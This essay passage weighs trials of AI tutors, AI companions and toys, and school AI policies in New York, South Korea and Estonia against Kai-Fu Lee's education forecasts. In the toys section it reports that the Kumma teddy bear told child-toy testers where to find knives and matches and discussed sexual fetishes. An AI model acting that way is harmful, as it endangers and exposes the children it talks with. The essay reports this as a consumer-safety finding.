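Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger gain from a trial of 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the lesson, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a discussion. Pupils in these classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect might be tiny or larger than that of most human tutoring. Google was testing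 its own product, although an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

In Sierra Leone, the pupils who started out best at maths gained the most from Gemini. The effect fell by about 0.2 for each standard deviation by which a pupil's starting score was lower, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would gain only about 0.06. Lee had told Amanpour and Company that an AI companion could find out where a child is slow and build a stronger foundation, but Gemini helped children with weaker foundations less.

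The worst result comes from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues. It covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an assistant based on GPT-4o to their course websites. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities by 0.90. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

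Using the assistant is unlikely to have done this much damage. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access used it, and about 40 percent of those had only one session. If these users accounted for the whole average loss of 0.29 standard deviations, they would have lost about 1.9 standard deviations each, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent. Access might also have affected the other students, for instance if instructors answered fewer questions because they expected the AI to do so. Chance differences between instructors could also explain a good deal of the loss, since there were only 15 instructors in each group.

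Li and colleagues found a gain at universities, where they gave instructors more control by asking them to design AI tools for their own classes. They randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. Students' engagement and satisfaction did not change significantly.

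### Why the results differ

| Trial | How learners got help from AI | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | On request, answers included | 17 percent lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | On request, hints only | No clear change |
| Oreopoulos and Low | On request, hints only | +0.06 to +0.08 SD |
| Google and Fab AI | In lessons that a teacher led | +0.26 SD |
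| Liu and colleagues | On request, usually answers included | −0.37 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Through tools that the instructor designed | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

The trials differ in country, age group, test and comparison group, so a table like this can suggest explanations but can't establish them.

The evidence that giving away answers does harm is fairly good, because Bastani's team compared the two kinds of tutor within one trial. But GPT Tutor had the further advantage of a prompt that included the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, whereas GPT Base often got the maths wrong.

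*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a German experiment in which some of 334 university students had an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. The tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout did better than students who had to read on their own first, which is a reason not to make help too hard to get. This doesn't contradict the result from Turkey, because the restriction was on when students could use the tutor, not on whether it gave answers.

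However, withholding answers is not enough to make pupils learn more. GPT Tutor and Khanmigo both withheld them, and neither has been shown to improve learning much.

Pupils also have to use the tutor to benefit from it, and outside Sierra Leone they mostly didn't. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classrooms reached the 12 hours Google had asked for, and the average was about 15 hours. The remedial sessions in Tennessee ensured that pupils practised, but not that they consulted Khanmigo. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutor, which pupils were supposed to use for an hour a week. They averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

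Goblins did somewhat better in Arizona, where half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. But this was not a randomized trial, and the difference may exist because keener pupils did more problems.

Teachers probably explain much of the difference in use. In Sierra Leone the teacher decided when the class would work with Gemini and wrote the opening prompts, so pupils didn't have to decide to ask for help. Only 5 percent of the conversations, by volume, focused on getting direct answers, and about 2 percent of Gemini's messages gave a direct answer. The trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of the tablets and computers, the work in pairs or the new lesson format. Li and colleagues have a similar problem, because an instructor who redesigns part of a course around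 AI may also improve it in other ways.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested the structure more directly in a smaller experiment. Its most encouraging results on a delayed test came from building AI help into exercises that pupils had to master before moving on. The gains were only marginally significant, and mostly on material the pupils had practised.

The models themselves seem able to teach. In *StudentBench* (2026), students made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam. Each AI tutor was little more than a model and two prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for any keen student who wants a good tutor, but most students don't use it that way.

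Lee also assumed that AI would motivate pupils, telling ITU that well-targeted content would leave students "naturally incentivized to learn". So far this is the weakest part of his forecast. Most of the pupils in Tennessee ignored Khanmigo, whereas Golden Sparrow can't stop using Atoman in the story.

### Talking toys and companions

Children have been much more willing to use AI for company. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, 72 percent of teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once.

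Lee's prediction that Barbie would "come to life" on screens and through glasses is further from coming true. In 2015 Mattel, which makes Barbie, introduced Hello Barbie, a talking doll that chose its replies from about 8,000 recorded lines. Mattel dropped it within a few years. In June 2025 the company announced a partnership with OpenAI and said it expected to reveal a first product that year. It did not reveal one by the end of the year, and it said the first would be for families and older customers.

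Smaller companies released AI toys sooner. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG tested AI toys sold for children aged 3 to 12. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI then stopped the bear's maker, FoloToy, from using its models.

Character.AI, an app that lets users invent their own characters, comes closest to how children at Fountainhead Academy design their vPals. After families sued the company over teenagers' suicides, it ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person.

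Chen's warning about Golden Sparrow therefore applies better to companions than to tutors, because a child has to spend a lot of time with an AI before it can do what Atoman did. But he was wrong about the parents, at least in these cases. The Paks keep upgrading Atoman to push their son harder, while the parents who sued Character.AI wanted the company to stop.

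## How did schools respond to chatbots, and did the book foresee it?

In the story, the children get their vPals from their school, and Mama Kim works with Silver Sparrow and his vPal to find teaching methods that suit him, as Mind Matters describes. By contrast, pupils found ChatGPT online by themselves, and it would write an essay for anyone who asked. Schools then had to decide what to do about a product that they hadn't chosen and that nobody had designed for teaching.

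### New York City

New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks in January 2023 because it feared cheating. Los Angeles and other large districts did the same, according to Education Week (2023). A block on school networks does little to stop pupils from using a chatbot for homework at home. In May, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, said ChatGPT had caught the district off guard and began encouraging schools to use it.

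Teachers then waited almost three years for citywide guidance. In March 2026 the city introduced what Gothamist calls a "traffic-light approach", which allowed some uses, prohibited others and urged caution about the rest. More than 1,400 parents had called for a ban. Kamar Samuels, the new chancellor, replied that pupils were already using AI and that the city couldn't let fear paralyse it.

Less than six months later, Samuels and Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI in school, from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The city also banned companion chatbots in every grade, which would rule out using a vPal at school.

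In New York City, up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in five pilots. One uses Edia, which coaches pupils through maths problems and asks them to explain their reasoning. Pupils use it in class for about 20 minutes a week, and never for homework, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. That comes to about 12 hours over a 36-week school year, the same amount of time Google asked of pupils in Sierra Leone over eight weeks.

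Other American districts and states are restricting technology in schools, and Education Week (2026) describes New York as a bellwether for them. The city expects recommendations for future years in April 2027.

### Homework

In spring 2026, the think tank ThinkYoung surveyed 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries. Of these, 79 percent had used AI for homework but only 47 percent had received guidance on using it, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), Park Jung-hwan's Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. Among pupils without a teacher's guidance, 36 percent had AI do the assignment, compared with 18 percent of those with guidance. OpenAI uses the survey to argue that governments should support teachers. That may be right, but teachers who discuss AI with their classes may also set homework that is harder to hand over to a chatbot.

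In PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, pupils who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, cautioned that this doesn't show cause and effect, and weaker pupils may be more likely to ask for help. How pupils use chatbots also seems to matter. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that scores were lower where the chatbot wrote the essay, unless pupils had been taught in lessons to check its work.

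Many students are worried too. In a RAND survey of more than 1,200 people aged 12 to 29, reported by Briefly, 67 percent of the students said that using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking, up from 54 percent in an earlier survey.

Some schools turned to software meant to detect AI writing. A typical detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, so the detector flags very predictable text as probably AI-written. But people also write predictably, especially in a second language. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they rarely mislabelled essays by American eighth-graders.

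OpenAI's detector caught 26 percent of AI-written texts in the company's own tests and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. Suppose a chatbot wrote 20 out of 100 essays. The detector would flag about five of those and about seven of the 80 written by pupils, so most of the pupils flagged would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July 2023. Newer detectors do better on unedited text, but pupils can reword a chatbot's text. Teachers also have no way to confirm a suspicion, because there is no original to compare the essay with, as there is when a pupil copies from a website.

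Many teachers have instead changed how they assess pupils. Handwritten exams have made something of a comeback at American universities. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that exam booklet sales at the student store of the University of California, Berkeley, had risen 80 percent over two academic years. Piret Oppi, a manager of Estonia's national AI programme, wants teachers to look at how a pupil reached an answer. She also recommends looking at pupils' questions, doubts and corrections in *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. This takes more of a teacher's time than marking answers, and a chatbot can invent doubts and corrections too, so the approach probably works best when the teacher can talk to the pupil.

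The book seems to have missed the problem of cheating. Mind Matters' detailed account of the chapter doesn't mention it, and neither does any of Lee's seven forecasts about education. Lee was imagining a system that sets exercises for a child, which wouldn't need to do them as well. He predicted that AI would grade pupils' work but apparently didn't consider that pupils might use it to write that work, although GPT-3 could already write a passable short essay in 2021.

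### South Korea

South Korea, where the story is set, tried something much closer to what Lee describes. In February 2023 its education ministry began an initiative to personalize education with AI, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools*. Its main product was a set of digital textbooks that estimate each pupil's level, choose suitable exercises and show the teacher the results. Schools began using them in March 2025 for English, maths and computing in some grades. The government planned to cover most subjects by 2028, according to The Sun Malaysia's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks*.

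Teachers and parents objected before the textbooks arrived. In a December 2024 survey by a teachers' union, 98.5 percent of 2,626 teachers said training was insufficient, according to Seoulz. A union's survey may overstate the discontent, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Parents worried about their children's data and about more screen time. In January 2025 the ministry gave up its plan to make the textbooks mandatory that year and let schools choose whether to use them.

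By mid-February, 17 percent of schools had definitely adopted the textbooks. The figure was 50 percent in Daegu, 6.4 percent in Seoul and 1 percent in Sejong, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Less than Half a Month Before School Starts*. Politics explains some of the difference, since President Yoon Suk Yeol had championed the textbooks and Daegu had voted for him by a wide margin. Low adoption is therefore weaker evidence against the textbooks themselves than it looks.

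Yoon lost office in April after his attempt to impose martial law, and his successor had campaigned against the policy. In August lawmakers revoked the textbooks' official status, making them supplementary material. Schools could still use them but lost the government money that paid for subscriptions, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. Adoption fell from 37 percent of schools to under 20 percent, and the textbooks were still optional at the start of 2026.

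The government had spent more than 1.2 trillion won (£650 million) on the project and publishers another 800 billion, according to Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea*. Many pupils struggled to concentrate on the screens. Teachers reported more work, whereas Lee's case for AI in schools depends on it saving them time. One term is too short to tell whether the textbooks could have improved learning. The project failed because it lacked support from teachers, parents and the next government, even though South Korea had the technology and the money.

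### Estonia

Estonia's national programme, AI Leap, began with teachers. In August 2025 it gave those in upper secondary schools free access to the paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and set up groups where they could work out how to use them. The first year covered 154 schools and about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11. Pupils got their own app, Iti, only in late January 2026, partly because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law.

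The University of Tartu and OpenAI built Iti on ChatGPT. In an example from Apolitical, a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods. ChatGPT writes one, whereas Iti responds with questions about what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Iti's developers test it against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it helps pupils plan and catch their own mistakes.

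By March, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts. Just under half of them used Iti each week, which is fewer than one in five of the pupils in the programme. The 182 people surveyed rated the app 3.07 out of 5 on average. Its net promoter score was −27.5, which means that people unlikely to recommend it outnumbered its keen supporters by 27.5 percentage points. Pupils who only want the essay can still use ordinary ChatGPT. An interviewer who visited five schools wrote in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) that people at some of them didn't know how to create an account.

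Nobody knows yet whether Iti helps pupils learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial with Stanford and OpenAI, but OpenAI's November 2026 report contained no results on learning. AI Leap has since expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach children up to about 16. But basic-school pupils don't get the app, and the programme there focuses on training teachers, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Laura Kalda, AI Leap's chief operations officer, told an Irish parliamentary committee that the programme was waiting for an impact study before approaching primary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

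Estonia has embraced chatbots more than almost any other country and New York has just restricted them, but both keep them away from younger pupils in school. In "Twin Sparrows", by contrast, Golden Sparrow gets his vPal before he turns six.

### Teachers' work

Lee predicted that AI would take over much of the routine work of teaching and leave teachers to be mentors. Many teachers have since taken up AI. In the United States, 61 percent were using AI tools in their classrooms at least a little by July 2025, up from 34 percent in December 2023, according to Education Week (2025). In Estonia, 47 percent of teachers surveyed in late 2024 had never used AI in their work. By the spring of 2026, 95 percent of nearly 800 teachers in an AI Leap survey had used it, though teachers who were keen on AI may have been more likely to respond.

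In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, about two-thirds of those who used AI used it to plan lessons, and only about a quarter to assess or mark pupils' work. Lee had expected AI to do the grading, but New York forbids teachers to grade with it, and a Greek framework of May 2026 prohibits fully automated assessment decisions. These rules are about what people will accept, so better software may not change them.

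Estimates of the time AI saves teachers vary widely. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week, while 723 teachers in AI Leap's survey estimated 1.8 hours on average. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity, ran a randomized trial with 259 science teachers in England and published the results in December 2024. Teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent about 56 minutes a week preparing lessons for two year groups, compared with about 81 minutes for the others. This counts only part of a teacher's preparation, so the full saving may be larger than 25 minutes. But even 1.8 hours is only about 5 percent of a 38-hour week, too little to turn an instructor into a mentor.

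Lee also expected teachers to direct the AI, and this is starting to happen on a small scale. In one of New York's pilots, teachers choose the texts and set the software's objectives and limits. The city hopes such tools will let a teacher concentrate on one small group while the other pupils get help with their own work. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, told the e-Governance Academy that schools need adults who can build children's social and emotional skills, but no longer need a teacher to be an encyclopaedia. When AI Leap held discussions with 950 pupils, the point they made most often was that AI can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026).

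A defender of Lee can reply that schools change slowly and that his forecast has fifteen years left to come true. ChatGPT is only four years old. New York's schools have already changed their chatbot policy several times and may do so again, and by 2041 many teachers will have grown up with chatbots.

But slowness doesn't explain why New York and South Korea adopted AI and then pulled back. Lee may have misjudged how teaching works. He treats exercises, marking and common questions as routine work that a school can separate from mentoring, yet teachers find out which pupils are confused or complacent largely by doing that work. Software can report some of this, as the Korean textbooks did, but a teacher learns less from a chart of wrong answers than from talking with a pupil about one of them. Pupils may also work harder for a teacher they know, which would help explain why so many ignored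 Khanmigo.

Lee has nearly made this objection himself. In remarks published by Peking University, he said that people will only ever entrust their children to a person, and he gave teaching as an example of work centred on care. If he is right, teachers' jobs are fairly safe, as he predicted. But parents who feel that way would probably also resist a school that hands explanations and exercises to a machine, even with a human mentor in the room.
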